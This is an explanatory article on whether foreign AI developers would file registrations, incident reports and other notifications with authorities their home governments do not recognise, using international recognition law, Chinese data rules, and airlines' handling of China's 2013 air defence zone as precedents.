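# Whether foreign AI developers would comply with notification rules of jurisdictions they do not recognise

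## What it means for a company not to recognise a jurisdiction

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence often start by asking developers for information. They may require a company to register, name someone inside the country who can receive official letters, submit a safety plan, or report a new model or a serious incident. Each of these is a notification duty, a legal demand that a company file information with an authority. The body that imposes the duty, called the requiring authority, is usually a national government, though it can also be a union of states such as the European Union. Many such duties extend to companies abroad because only a few countries are home to a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models), and the rest use models from other countries.

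A regulator has limited means of enforcing its rules against a company with no office, staff or bank account in its territory. It can expect little help from the company's home government if that government does not accept the regulator's government as lawful or thinks the rule is invalid. There is almost no record of frontier developers choosing whether to file a notification in these circumstances, so most of the evidence comes from airlines, shipping companies, traders and online platforms, which have faced similar choices repeatedly.

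### Governments recognise, companies do not

In everyday speech, anyone can "refuse to recognise" a court or a regulator, but the word has a narrower meaning in international law. *Recognition of states and governments* (Crawford, 2019), a chapter of a standard textbook, uses it for two related acts of states: recognising another entity as a state, and recognising a particular government as the one entitled to represent that state. A country can therefore accept that another country exists while refusing to deal with its current government.

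Some legal systems give very few people the power to recognise foreign states. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the parents of a boy born in Jerusalem wanted his passport to list "Israel" as his place of birth, and an act of Congress gave them that right. The Court struck down the provision, holding that only the President may decide which foreign sovereigns the United States recognises and that Congress may not make him contradict that decision in an official document. If Congress lacks this power, an American software company plainly lacks it too. The case also shows that recognition can be partial, since the United States had recognised Israel since 1948 but at the time of the case acknowledged no country's sovereignty over Jerusalem.

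A company's position on recognition derives from its home government's. Filing a registration form cannot turn an unrecognised government into a recognised one, whatever the form's wording. Even governments rarely grant recognition unintentionally. Crawford treats recognition as a matter of the state's intention, and cites the jurist Hersch Lauterpacht for a short list of acts that imply it: a bilateral treaty, the formal opening of diplomatic relations and, probably, the formal acceptance of a consul. Negotiations and unofficial representation do not imply recognition. The risk for a company that files is political, because its home government may dislike the filing or the authority that requires it may publicise it.

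An authority that requires notification can have power even if it is not recognised. Lawyers have long argued over whether recognition creates a state (the constitutive view) or merely acknowledges one that already exists (the declaratory view). Crawford finds substantial state practice behind the declaratory view. For example, Arab governments that denied Israel recognition still held it to international humanitarian law. He also describes the Tinoco arbitration, which concerned concessions granted by a revolutionary Costa Rican government that several states, including Britain, had never recognised. The arbitrator, William Howard Taft, found that it had nonetheless been the country's government because it had held effective control for thirty months. Similarly, an authority that controls the local internet providers can block an app whether or not foreign states recognise that authority.

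The phrase "does not recognise" also covers several attitudes. Crawford reports five, from a taxonomy by the legal scholar Colin Warbrick. A government may be deliberately neutral on whether the entity is a state; it may accept that the entity is legally a state but withhold recognition for political reasons; it may think recognition unlawful or premature; it may consider itself bound by custom or treaty to withhold it; or it may be following an order of the UN Security Council. A government of the second kind may not mind if its companies file papers with the authority, while one following a Security Council order may well forbid it. Predicting what a company will do therefore requires knowing what its home government orders, permits or quietly tolerates, and the official position on recognition is only a rough guide to that.

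### Three situations that look alike

Three different disputes go under the name of not recognising a jurisdiction. They differ in who objects, and to what.

In the plainest case, that of the *unrecognised authority*, the company's home government does not accept the authority imposing the rule as a state or a lawful government. A Shanghai company that receives a demand from Taiwan is in this position. Neither Beijing nor Taipei officially recognises the other, as a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Taiwan opposition says ban of China's Xiaohongshu app is censorship*, notes, and Beijing claims Taiwan as part of its territory. The state-run Global Times' *Why does Xiaohongshu, an app for pet videos and life tips* refers to "Taiwan authorities" and "DPP authorities", after the ruling Democratic Progressive Party, so even how a mainland company addresses a letter to Taipei is a political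 choice.

A *contested rule* is one whose validity the home government rejects even though it fully recognises the state that made it. Japan, for example, has diplomatic relations with China. But when China announced an air defence identification zone over the East China Sea in 2013 and told aircraft to report their flight plans, Japan's foreign minister declared that the measures had "no validity whatsoever on Japan", according to the Embassy of Japan in the Philippines' *Statement by the Minister for Foreign-Affairs on the announcement* (2013). Japanese airlines flying through the zone had to decide whether to obey a rule that their own government called void.

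*Denied jurisdiction* is a company's own claim that a foreign law does not apply to it, and it needs no government's support. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, made this claim to Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, in January 2025. According to the authority's order, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), DeepSeek replied that it had not entered the Italian market and that the EU's data protection regulation did not apply to its processing. The Garante disagreed because people in Italy could still use the service through its website. The dispute was about whether DeepSeek offered a service to people in Italy, which is a question of fact and statutory wording that a court can settle. Neither side questioned whether Italy was a state or could make law.

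That last point separates denied jurisdiction from the other two situations. A company that claims a law does not reach it can lose the argument and comply, with some embarrassment and perhaps a fine. But when a company faces an unrecognised authority, neither the company nor any court that both sides would accept can resolve the underlying dispute.

The situations can overlap. A Shanghai company could deny Taipei's jurisdiction by saying that it does no business in Taiwan, without mentioning sovereignty. It might prefer that answer because it offends nobody at home. An observer who hears only the company's stated reason may therefore misclassify the case.

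### What a notification duty asks for

Notification duties vary widely in how much a company must disclose. The lightest require the company's name, legal form and address, most of which anyone could find in a public register in its home country.

The next requirement is a local representative, a person or firm inside the jurisdiction whom the foreign company names to receive and answer official demands. Naming one adds little paperwork but gives the authority someone to summon. The EU's data protection regulation requires companies outside the Union that fall within its scope to name a representative in writing, and the Garante listed DeepSeek's failure to do so among the company's violations. Christakis and Raj (2026), in *DeepSeek One Year Later*, a study of how regulators responded to the company, count the requirement as an important enforcement tool.

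In a periodic plan, a company tells the authority what it intends to do. An AI developer might report each year how it tests models for dangerous abilities and what it would do if it found one. The authority can later compare the company's conduct with the plan.

Incident reports are more uncomfortable because the company has to admit that something went wrong, usually before it fully understands why, and the report may become evidence in a lawsuit. If the incident exposed a weakness that the company has not yet fixed, anyone who reads the report also learns where the weakness is.

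Technical documents reveal the most: how the developer built and trained a model, on what data, and how the model performed in tests. The Garante sought some of this information in its first letter to DeepSeek. According to Christakis and Raj, it asked which personal data the company collected, from what sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether the company stored them on servers in China. Technical documents are commercially valuable, and the developer's home government could object to their export on security grounds even if it has no dispute with the authority requesting them.

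Besides disclosing information, a filing can concede something about the authority's status or reach, and filings that disclose more do not necessarily concede more. Naming a local representative discloses almost nothing, but the company accepts by doing so that local officials may address demands to it. An emailed warning about a dangerous fault could disclose a good deal and concede very little, since people often warn strangers of danger. If this is right, a company may balk at the simplest registration form from an authority it does not recognise and still be willing to send it an urgent safety report, whereas a company worried only about trade secrets would do the opposite.

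### Five possible responses

First, a company can *file openly*, supplying what the authority asks for in its own name and without reservation, even if its home government does not recognise that authority. Liu (2025) reports for CNN, in *Taiwan bans popular Chinese social media app amid growing number of fraud*, that Facebook, Google, LINE and TikTok have all appointed legal representatives in Taiwan, according to its interior ministry. None of these companies' home governments formally recognises Taiwan, and TikTok's parent at the time, ByteDance, is Chinese.

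A company can make a *without-prejudice filing*, which supplies the same information along with a statement that the filing concedes nothing about the authority's status or claims. The best-known model is a U.S. State Department statement from 2013, quoted by Arizona Public Radio (2013). The department said it expected American airlines to follow notices such as China's for the new air zone, and added that this "does not indicate U.S. government acceptance of China's requirements". The airlines did not have to add reservations to their flight plans, because the department had made one publicly for them. A company that must make its own reservation is worse placed, because the authority may reject a form with a disclaimer, particularly if it wanted the filing partly as an acknowledgement.

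A company can *file through another entity*, such as a subsidiary in a third country, a distributor or a local partner. This is one kind of dual-track arrangement, in which a company meets a duty through a separate channel, entity or name so that neither side concedes the other's status. A distributor can register an address, but it cannot explain why a model behaved badly unless the developer tells it, so the authority needs some assurance that the developer will.

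The company can *stay silent*, as the parent company of Xiaohongshu, a Shanghai social media app also known as RedNote, has done in Taiwan. The Straits Times' *Taiwan says Chinese app Xiaohongshu to remain blocked over fraud* reports that in November 2026 Taiwan's interior ministry extended its block on the app indefinitely and said the parent company had ignored official notices and refused to appoint a legal representative or register for tax. Silence is difficult to use as evidence because officials in Taipei could not tell from it whether the company feared Beijing's reaction, judged the market too small for the trouble, or did not care.

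Finally, it can *leave the market*, so that the duty no longer applies, but this can be difficult to do completely. DeepSeek told the Garante that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and the Garante confirmed this but found the website still open to existing users. Developers that release open weights, meaning model parameters published for anyone to download and run, can close their own service in a country but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

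Denial of jurisdiction is missing from this list because it is a reason, and a company that gives it still has to choose what to do. DeepSeek denied that the law applied, but it also answered the Garante's letter within a day and withdrew its app at the same time. Companies also change course, so what a company does in the first week of a dispute may be a poor guide to what it eventually does. Japanese airlines had already begun sending China their flight plans when the Japanese government ordered them to stop, according to CSIS, a Washington research institute. DeepSeek named an EU representative in late May 2025, four months after it told Italy that EU law did not apply to it.

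### The pairs that matter for AI

Most leading AI developers are based in the United States or China, so a few pairs of developer and authority account for most cases.

| Developer and requiring authority | Home government's position | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese developers and Taiwan | No recognition; Beijing claims the territory as its own | Unrecognised authority |
| US developers and Taiwan | No formal recognition, but close dealings under US law | Unrecognised authority in form, with little practical obstacle |
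| Chinese and US developers and the EU | Recognition, with occasional disputes over the reach of EU rules | Usually denied jurisdiction, at times a contested rule |

Chinese developers subject to Taiwan's rules are the strict case of non-recognition. Their home government rejects Taiwan's authority to make rules at all, so no redrafting would remove the objection. However, TikTok's appointment of a representative shows that not every company with a Chinese parent can be assumed to refuse.

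American developers are in a much easier position in Taiwan, although their government does not formally recognise it either. The Taiwan Relations Act provides that the absence of diplomatic relations or recognition shall not affect how American law applies to Taiwan. A further clause, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Application to Taiwan of laws and international agreements*, provides that references to foreign countries or governments in American statutes include Taiwan. These provisions govern American law and do not oblige anyone to obey Taiwan's, but they make it hard to imagine the U.S. government taking offence if a developer registered in Taipei.

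Disputes with the EU are the most common of the three. Christakis and Raj list investigations of DeepSeek in Italy and twelve other EU countries. Italy's Garante had also blocked OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2023, but OpenAI cooperated and the block ended within weeks. Neither the Chinese nor the US government denies that the EU and its member states can make law, so companies normally object to a rule's reach, cost or content, and can settle the dispute by filing. That could change if either government declared a European AI rule invalid and ordered its developers not to comply, as Japan ordered its airlines, because a developer that filed would then be disobeying its own government.

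## Whether the law allows a company to file with an unrecognised authority

The international law of recognition binds states and does not forbid a private company to file with a government that its own government does not recognise. Filing may still be unlawful if the company lacks a permit it needs from its home government, if sanctions forbid dealings with the authority, or if the home government restricts what companies may tell foreign officials. Chinese law contains restrictions of this last kind, though their wording covers a filing in Brussels much more clearly than one in Taipei.

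### The duty not to recognise

Governments mostly withhold recognition as a matter of policy, but sometimes international law requires them to. Under Article 41 of the articles on state responsibility, written by the United Nations' International Law Commission, no state may recognise as lawful a situation created by a serious breach of a peremptory norm, or help to maintain it. Peremptory norms are the few rules, such as the ban on aggression, that states cannot set aside by agreement. A breach is serious if it is gross or systematic.

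The Commission's commentary, reproduced in the United Nations' *Particular consequences of a serious breach of an obligation under this chapter*, extends the duty to acts that only imply recognition. After Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, for example, the Security Council called on states to refrain from "any action or dealing that might be interpreted as a recognition". The separate ban on helping to maintain the situation covers even conduct that does not imply recognition.

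International judges have not treated every official act as recognition, however. In a case between Germany and Italy, included in the commentary's collection of later cases, the International Court of Justice held that a court does not approve a state's unlawful conduct by granting that state immunity from suit. Similarly, an arbitral tribunal found that UN resolutions did not stop it from accepting that Ukraine and Russia had a dispute over Crimea's status. If courts can take note of a situation without approving it, a company can surely do the same when it fills in a form.

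The duty also applies to few places. It is relevant to northern Cyprus, where the Security Council called the 1983 declaration of independence legally invalid and asked states not to recognise the result. Most governments withhold recognition from Taiwan as a matter of policy and because of their relations with Beijing, not because of this duty. Beijing's objection to a Chinese developer filing in Taipei therefore rests on its own claim to Taiwan rather than on Article 41. The duty also does not apply when a rule is contested or jurisdiction is denied.

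In an advisory opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice (1971) explained what the duty forbids. South Africa had governed the territory under a League of Nations mandate and stayed on after the United Nations ended it. The Court held that UN members must not make treaties with South Africa in which it claimed to act for Namibia, send consuls there, or enter into economic and other dealings that "may entrench its authority over the Territory". These obligations all fall on states. The Court left the UN's political organs to decide exactly which acts to allow, so a company would have found any ban in its own country's legislation.

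The Court also made an exception, which lawyers now call the Namibia exception. It held that non-recognition should not deprive the people of Namibia of the benefits of international cooperation. South Africa's official acts there were invalid, but other states could not disregard acts such as the registration of births, deaths and marriages, because doing so would only hurt the inhabitants.

An AI incident report fits the purpose of the exception quite well. If a developer discovers that its model gives dangerous medical advice in the local language, a warning benefits the inhabitants, whoever governs them. An annual licence fee is closer to the dealings that the Court thought might entrench an unlawful authority. But the exception concerns whether others must treat the authority's own acts as void. It might help a company that wants a court at home to accept a registration certificate issued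 by the authority. It does not give the company a right to file, but a private company does not need one because the duty never applied to it.

### Why a company's filing does not commit its government

A private company cannot grant recognition by filing, because recognition depends on a state's intention. The rules on state responsibility lead to the same result. Under the Commission's articles, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, bodies it has empowered to exercise governmental authority (Article 5), and people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8). A developer that registers a chatbot abroad to keep its customers there fits none of these descriptions.

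The argument is weaker for companies that are closer to the state. Ownership alone does not make a company's conduct the state's, because the Commission treats a state-owned company as separate unless it exercises governmental authority or the state uses its control to bring about a particular result. If a ministry orders a state-owned laboratory to register with an unrecognised authority, however, the filing is the state's own conduct. Where Article 41 applies, that filing could be unlawful if it implies recognition or helps to maintain an unlawful regime. The government could reduce the risk of implying recognition by announcing that it concedes nothing by the filing, as the U.S. State Department did for American airlines in 2013. The announcement would not reduce the risk of unlawful assistance, which can arise even when no recognition is implied.

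Filing is risky for a private company that outsiders believe to be under government control. A Chinese developer might register in Taipei on its own initiative, yet Taiwanese politicians could present the filing as a sign of Beijing's consent. Beijing might then punish the company for giving them the opportunity, and the rules on attribution would do little to protect it.

### Statutes that set recognition aside

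Courts and officials still have to deal with the companies and laws of places their country does not recognise, and some legislatures have passed laws on how to do so.

The Taiwan Relations Act goes furthest. It applies American laws on foreign states to Taiwan, removes any requirement of recognition or diplomatic relations in American law, and preserves Taiwan's capacity to sue and be sued in American courts (Justia, *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*). In the US Code's *Taiwan Relations* (2024), Congress declares that American policy is to promote close commercial relations with the people on Taiwan. The same source reproduces a 1996 order in which President Clinton designated the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office, Taiwan's unofficial mission in the United States, to give assurances on Taiwan's behalf.

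An American developer that registers in Taipei acts in line with its own government's stated policy. Taiwan could in principle sue the developer in an American court, but American courts ordinarily refuse to collect another country's fines or taxes. A developer with no assets in Taiwan would have little to fear from a Taiwanese fine unless Taiwan could also block its service.

The UK's *Foreign Corporations Act 1991* is much narrower. It covers only the corporate status of a body formed in an unrecognised territory, including its capacity and constitution. British courts must decide these questions by the territory's law, as if Britain recognised the territory as a state, provided that a settled court system applies the law there. The Act does not govern whether a British developer may register a model in Taipei, but it could support a dual-track arrangement. If the developer formed a Taiwanese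 subsidiary to file on its behalf, British courts would treat the subsidiary as a company that can own property and make contracts.

Australia has a similar law, the *Foreign Corporations (Application of Laws) Act 1989*, which applies whether or not Australia recognises the foreign state or government concerned. The Act refers to local law without mentioning a local government, using the phrase "the law applied by the people in the place". Clinton's order uses almost the same phrase for Taiwan. Officials who need a notification form that two hostile governments can both tolerate could use this wording.

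### The Turkish airline and northern Cyprus

An English case shows how a dispute over recognition can obstruct a company. In 2006 the Turkish airline Kıbrıs Türk Hava Yolları asked the British government for permits to fly between Britain and northern Cyprus. Turkish Cypriot authorities govern the north as a separate republic, which only Turkey recognises. The transport secretary refused, and the Court of Appeal upheld the refusal in 2010.

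The judges decided the case under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty that governs civil aviation. Under the convention, a scheduled flight into a state's territory needs that state's permission, and the state designates the airports where international flights may land. The Republic of Cyprus, whose sovereignty over the whole island Britain recognises, opposed the flights. The airline argued that Cyprus had lost these rights over the north when it lost control there. Lord Justice Richards disagreed, because Cyprus could still grant or refuse permission without controlling the area.

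The government had also argued that a permit would treat the northern authorities' aviation rules as legally effective, which English law does not allow for an unrecognised state. The High Court judge had accepted this and had also held that the permits would be acts of recognition. The government did not defend the finding on recognition on appeal, and the Court of Appeal did not decide the argument about legal effect. The case is therefore weaker authority than it may appear for the view that non-recognition alone can block a permit.

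The judges rejected the airline's attempt to use the Namibia exception. English courts had developed a version of it for everyday life. Lord Donaldson had observed in 1986 that treating a government as outside the law is quite different from treating its people as outlaws who cannot marry or buy goods on credit. In 2002 a judge had recognised a northern Cypriot divorce. Richards accepted that direct flights would matter greatly to people in the north, but held that licensing international aviation was a public function and that its effects on private lives did not bring it within the exception.

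An AI developer would not face most of the airline's difficulties. The airline needed a permit from London, but a developer does not ordinarily need its home government's permission to register abroad. The airline lost because a treaty gives a recognised government the exclusive right to admit air services to territory it does not control, and no treaty gives a government that right over AI services. The ruling would matter more if the developer did need approval, such as an export licence to send technical documents about a model. An opponent could then argue that the licensing officials were giving effect to an unrecognised authority's rules, and pointing to the benefit for local people would probably not answer that argument.

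Commercial travel to the north remained possible after the ruling. Brick Court Chambers, where the government's barrister practised, noted that travellers from Britain would have to continue changing planes in Turkey, which recognises the northern authorities. A developer might similarly file through a subsidiary in a third country.

### American rules on boycotts and sanctions

American law forbids companies to answer certain questions from foreign governments. The anti-boycott provisions of the Export Administration Regulations were a response to the Arab League's boycott of Israel. They prohibit American companies from supplying information about their business relations with a boycotted country or blacklisted firms in order to comply with a foreign boycott that the United States does not support. Companies must also report such requests to the Commerce Department.

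A form that asks only for an address, a safety plan or an account of an accident does not raise this problem, but a single extra question could. If a regulator asked an American developer to declare that it had no suppliers in Israel, the developer could fill in the rest of the form but would risk a penalty by answering that question. The same might be true if a Chinese authority demanded that the developer declare it had no ties with Taiwan, since American statutes that mention foreign countries generally include Taiwan.

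Under sanctions law, who receives a filing matters more than what it contains. Without a licence or an exemption, American companies may not deal with people and organisations whose property the Treasury Department has blocked, and paying one of them a registration fee clearly counts as dealing. A free filing is harder to classify, because the bans usually cover services as well as money, and a report might count as a service to the authority that receives it. Shipping companies have had to consider this question about the Houthis in Yemen, whom the United States designates as a terrorist organisation. AI developers are unlikely to face the problem at present, because the United States has no comparable sanctions on Taiwan's government or the EU, and a developer that is barred from serving a sanctioned territory has little reason to register there.

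### Chinese limits on giving data to foreign authorities

Chinese developers face broader restrictions. Under Article 36 of the Data Security Law, organisations and individuals in China may not give data stored in the country to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without approval from the competent Chinese authorities. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law sets the same rule for personal information. Clifford Chance's *PRC Data Security Law* (2021) puts the maximum fine for breaching Article 36 at five million yuan (roughly $700,000).

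Article 36 contains no exception for harmless data. Read literally, it applies even to a company's address if the address is stored on a server in Shanghai and the recipient is a law enforcement body. A regulator that can investigate and fine companies, such as Italy's Garante, appears to be a law enforcement body, while an office that only keeps a register may not be. A developer can also avoid the article by answering from records it keeps outside China, which gives it a reason to file through a foreign subsidiary. DeepSeek answered the Garante within a day in 2025, which left little time to seek approval, but it could deny that EU law applied without handing over any stored data.

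In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, adopted rules aimed at the foreign demands themselves. The opening articles, reproduced in Sinocism's *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial* (2026), have the Justice Ministry and other agencies decide whether a foreign state has exceeded its jurisdiction. The agencies consider whether the measure violates international law, whether the conduct has an appropriate connection with that state, and whether the measure harms Chinese interests. No organisation or individual may carry out an improper measure or help to do so. A Chinese company that genuinely needs to comply may apply for permission, stating its reasons and how far it needs to comply.

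The rules also cover organisations outside China that help to carry out an improper measure, according to *中国关于不当域外管辖的规定*, a law firm's briefing for foreign banks (郑, 应 and colleagues, 2026). A firm in Dublin that acts as a Chinese developer's local representative might therefore, in theory, fall under them. Foreign organisations that promote a measure or take part in it risk being placed on a "malicious entity" list. The penalties include frozen assets, entry bans and limits on receiving data from China.

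Within weeks, in May 2026, China's Justice Ministry and other departments found that the EU had exercised improper jurisdiction by demanding extensive and unnecessary information located in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *2026年中国反制裁制度最新进展* (2026). The EU made the demand under its Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which lets it investigate whether foreign state support distorts competition in Europe.

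A wide-ranging demand for documents in a subsidy case is very different from an ordinary registration form, so the finding does not suggest that Beijing would object to every European notification duty. But it shows that a dispute over a law's reach can lead to a contested rule. If the ministry made the same finding about an EU demand for technical documents on a Chinese AI model, the developer would need Beijing's permission to comply.

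That same month China's Commerce Ministry issued its first blocking order, which forbids anyone in China to comply with American sanctions on five Chinese oil refineries. The order relied on older rules from 2021. Paul Hastings' *China expands legal toolkit to counter foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction* explains that those rules concern foreign measures that stop Chinese parties from trading normally with parties in third countries. A duty to report one's own model to a foreign regulator is not that kind of measure, so the 2021 rules are unlikely to prevent a developer from filing.

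### Whether the Chinese limits cover Taiwan

These laws restrict what companies may do for foreign authorities, but Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China. If Chinese officials applied the laws to a filing in Taipei, they would have to explain why they were treating a Taiwanese ministry as foreign.

English translations can obscure the difficulty. China Daily's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) has Article 36 refer first to "foreign" authorities and then forbid disclosure to any "overseas" body, a term that could cover Taiwan even if "foreign" does not. The Chinese original uses *waiguo*, meaning a foreign country, in both places. Chinese drafters have a broader term, *jingwai*, for everything outside the mainland, which can include Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau. DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* makes explicit that the law's territorial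 scope is the mainland. Data sent from Shanghai to Taipei therefore leaves the territory where the law mainly applies, but on Beijing's view of Taiwan it does not reach a foreign body.

The 2026 rules are narrower still, since they concern measures by a "foreign state". The official summary, Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026), likewise defines these measures as actions by "a foreign country". A ministry that invoked the rules against Taipei would be describing Taiwan as a foreign state, a description Beijing rejects.

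| Chinese rule | Filing with an EU regulator | Filing with a Taiwanese ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law, Article 36 | Needs approval if the regulator counts as a law enforcement body and the data is stored in China | Not covered by the Chinese wording, though officials could argue by analogy |
| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 41 | The same, for personal information | The same |
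| 2026 rules on foreign jurisdiction | Forbidden without permission if the duty counts as an improper measure | Not covered, unless Beijing treats Taiwan as a foreign state |
| 2021 blocking rules | Unlikely to apply to a company's report about itself | Unlikely to apply, for the same reason |

Officials could still try to extend the laws to Taiwan. Chinese courts may already handle civil cases involving Taiwan by reference to the procedure for foreign-related cases, without conceding that Taiwan is foreign, and a ministry might apply Article 36 in the same way. The article's apparent purpose is to keep other authorities from obtaining data in China without Beijing's consent, which applies to authorities in Taipei at least as much as to those in Rome. A company could object that the text provides no basis for a fine, but few Chinese companies would want to argue publicly that Beijing had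 misclassified Taiwan.

To stop a filing, Beijing could also rely on its laws against secession or have an official telephone the company. Ordinary export controls on data may apply too, whoever the recipient is. Chen (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, notes that some kinds of data need official approval before they leave the country. That requirement could affect a technical file, but it would hardly matter for a form with a name and an address.

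No Chinese blocking rule therefore clearly forbids a mainland company from sending Taipei only such a form, although the company might also need Taiwan's permission to do business there. We can infer little from this about whether it would send one. ByteDance and Xiaohongshu's parent were subject to the same Chinese laws, yet TikTok appointed a representative in Taiwan and Xiaohongshu's parent refused. The laws cannot explain this difference, though TikTok's operations outside the mainland may explain some of it.

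Airlines have also acted without waiting for lawyers to agree. According to evidence in the Cyprus case, several American and European airlines flew to Taiwan in the 1980s despite strong protests from Beijing. Lawyers still disagreed decades later about whether the airlines had needed Beijing's permission under the Chicago Convention. Stefan Talmon, a law professor who appeared for the Turkish airline, changed his view of the relevant articles between 2005 and 2009, and the Court of Appeal preferred his earlier view.

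## Airlines in disputed airspace

In November 2013 China demanded the same filing from every airline that crossed part of the East China Sea, and the airlines' home governments gave them different instructions. The episode is close to a natural experiment, because similar airlines received different instructions without a researcher assigning them. It mostly concerns a contested rule, but Taiwan's airlines faced an unrecognised authority. Airline crews over northern Cyprus also face one, as two rival control centres give orders there.

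### What China asked for

An air defence identification zone is an area outside a country's airspace in which it asks aircraft to identify themselves, so that its air force has time to tell an airliner from an attacker. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Air Defense Identification Zone (ADIZ)*, the United States created the first zones in 1950, and Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had theirs long before China did. No treaty governs these zones, and declaring a zone does not extend a country's territory.

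These zones are separate from the air traffic control system. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, divides the world into flight information regions, each with a designated control centre. China's zone extended beyond the regions that Chinese controllers manage and overlapped the Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese defence zones. A flight from Tokyo to Taipei could therefore cross China's zone without entering Chinese airspace.

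The rules, reproduced in China Daily's *Announcement of the Aircraft Identification Rules for the East China Sea* (2013), took effect on 23 November, the day China announced them. Aircraft had to report their flight plans to China's foreign ministry or civil aviation administration, answer radio calls, keep their transponders on and display their nationality and registration. China's armed forces would take "defensive emergency measures" against aircraft that did not cooperate. The United States objected that the rules covered aircraft that were only passing through, whereas its own rules apply to foreign aircraft only if they are flying to or from American airspace.

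Filing took almost no effort. Selleck (2016), in *New China ADIZ*, advised operators to send a copy of their usual flight plan to two Chinese addresses on the aviation message network. They needed a Chinese permit only if they entered Chinese airspace. A flight plan identifies the aircraft, its operator and its route, which controllers along the way need anyway, so the extra copy disclosed little more than a company's entry in a public register would. But The Hindu reported that observers had begun to treat an airline's filing as a sign of its government's position on the zone.

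Many airlines had to decide quickly. *China Defense Zone Worries Airlines* (2013) cites an estimate by the flight-data company OAG that more than 1,000 flights a day, about 6% of east Asian air traffic, probably crossed the zone.

### Japan's airlines file, then stop

Most airlines responded at first by filing flight plans with China. AviationNews.eu's *Asian airlines to give flight plans to China after airspace zone* reports that officials in Hong Kong and Taiwan said their carriers must send plans, and that Singapore Airlines and Qantas said they would keep China informed. An official at Japan's Civil Aviation Bureau expected that Japanese airlines would probably have to file plans too, for flights to places other than mainland China. Japan Airlines and ANA began filing.

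On 26 November the Japanese government then said that private airlines did not have to follow China's demands, and the airlines' industry association met that day and agreed to stop complying. Japan Airlines ended its filings at the start of 27 November, and ANA stopped too, according to IndustryWeek's *Japanese Airlines Stop Obeying China's Air Zone Rules* (2013). The Congressional Research Service describes the government's intervention as an order, but Japan Airlines' own announcement, reported in TTG Asia's *Airlines defy China airspace ruling* (2013), called it a request.

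The airlines also had a new reason to think stopping was safe. A Japan Airlines spokesman said the association made its decision after China gave assurances, through the Japanese foreign ministry, that it did not intend to obstruct commercial flights. Because the request and the assurances came so close together, it is impossible to tell from the airlines' behaviour whether they would have complied with the request alone.

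The airlines' refusal was also limited. The Congressional Research Service says it covered routes through the zone that did not enter Chinese airspace, such as Tokyo to Taipei. Scheduled flights to Shanghai need China's permission anyway, so the airlines presumably kept filing plans for them. Japan asked the airlines to withhold information only where China had no accepted right to demand it.

### South Korea reverses its instruction

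Reports about South Korean airlines conflict because the government changed its position twice. At first a transport ministry official said South Korean aircraft would send flight plans to China, and Korean Air said the same. By 26 November the government had said it would not notify China, Wang and Shih reported in *China's ADIZ not connected to sovereignty* (2013). On 1 December an official confirmed that the government had told airlines not to file, according to Kyodo's *S. Korean instructs airlines not to comply with China air zone rules* (2013).

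*Seoul to Allow South Korean Airlines to Recognize New China Defense Zone* (2013) reports that the transport minister, Suh Seoung-hwan, dropped the instruction on 11 December and said airlines could decide for themselves. The next day an Asiana spokeswoman said, "We started submitting flight plans as of today," and Korean Air said it was also complying. SBS News' *South Korean airlines to comply with China's air zone rules* notes that many regarded the new policy as tacit approval, although the government still officially rejected the zone.

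Korean Air's actions in the meantime are less clear. Connecticut Public's *U.S. Urges Commercial Airlines To Comply With New Chinese Air Zone* cites a BBC report from about the end of November that still listed the airline among the carriers that said they would notify China.

Asiana's reversal is the best evidence that instructions from home governments mattered. China's demand was the same on 12 December as a week earlier, no action against an airliner had been reported, and South Korea still rejected the zone. The main change was that the South Korean government no longer told its airlines to refuse, and Asiana filed within a day. South Korea had also expanded its own defence zone on 8 December, which may have made the concession easier for the government but would hardly have given an airline its own reason to start filing.

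### The American reservation

The United States rejected the zone as firmly as Japan did, and within days flew two B-52 bombers through it without notifying China. US airlines nevertheless filed flight plans with China. When a reporter asked on 29 November whether the State Department had any guidance for them, the department said it "generally expects" American carriers abroad to follow notices to airmen, the safety bulletins that aviation authorities issue to pilots. It added that this did not mean it accepted China's requirements.

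The expectation covers notices from every foreign country and does not mention filing a plan with China, so an airline that filed could say it was following ordinary safety practice. The Federal Aviation Administration had also sent China's requirements to airlines, as it routinely did with such notices. United, American and Delta filed plans, according to Aviation News Online's *US airlines cede to China flight plan demands*.

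Journalists immediately challenged the distinction. The USC US-China Institute's *Statements on China's East China Sea Air Defense Identification Zone* includes their 2 December exchange with Jen Psaki, the department's spokesperson. They asked how the government could reject a rule that its airlines were following. Psaki said the airlines' conduct had "absolutely no bearing" on American policy and cited the military flights as evidence of that policy. She would not say what the aviation agency had told the airlines.

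Her answer relied on an existing division between civil and military aircraft. Hsu (2014) explains in *Air Defense Identification Zone Intended to Provide China Greater Flexibility* that countries widely accept international regulation of civil aircraft but leave military and other state aircraft almost unregulated outside national airspace. The United States could therefore use its air force to show its objection while its airlines filed flight plans. A government without a comparable way to object would have to rely on the wording of its reservation.

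The reservation preserved the American legal position, but China still used the filings politically. According to the Congressional Research Service, China's foreign ministry thanked the United States for its "constructive attitude", and Chinese media cited the statement in support of the zone's legitimacy. Randy Forbes, a member of Congress, complained that by filing "U.S. airlines will be acknowledging the validity of China's ADIZ". Japanese officials worried that their ally had given way. A company that files without prejudice is likely to draw similar reactions, even if its lawyers believe it has conceded nothing.

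### Taiwan files with Beijing

Taiwan's airlines complied almost immediately despite the lack of recognition. Taiwan's Civil Aeronautics Administration said it would send China flight plans on behalf of every carrier flying from Taiwan through the zone, covering about 100 flights a day. Foreign airlines operated half of these flights, according to Want China Times (2013). If Japanese airlines were among them, Taipei was giving Beijing some of the information that those airlines were withholding on their own government's advice.

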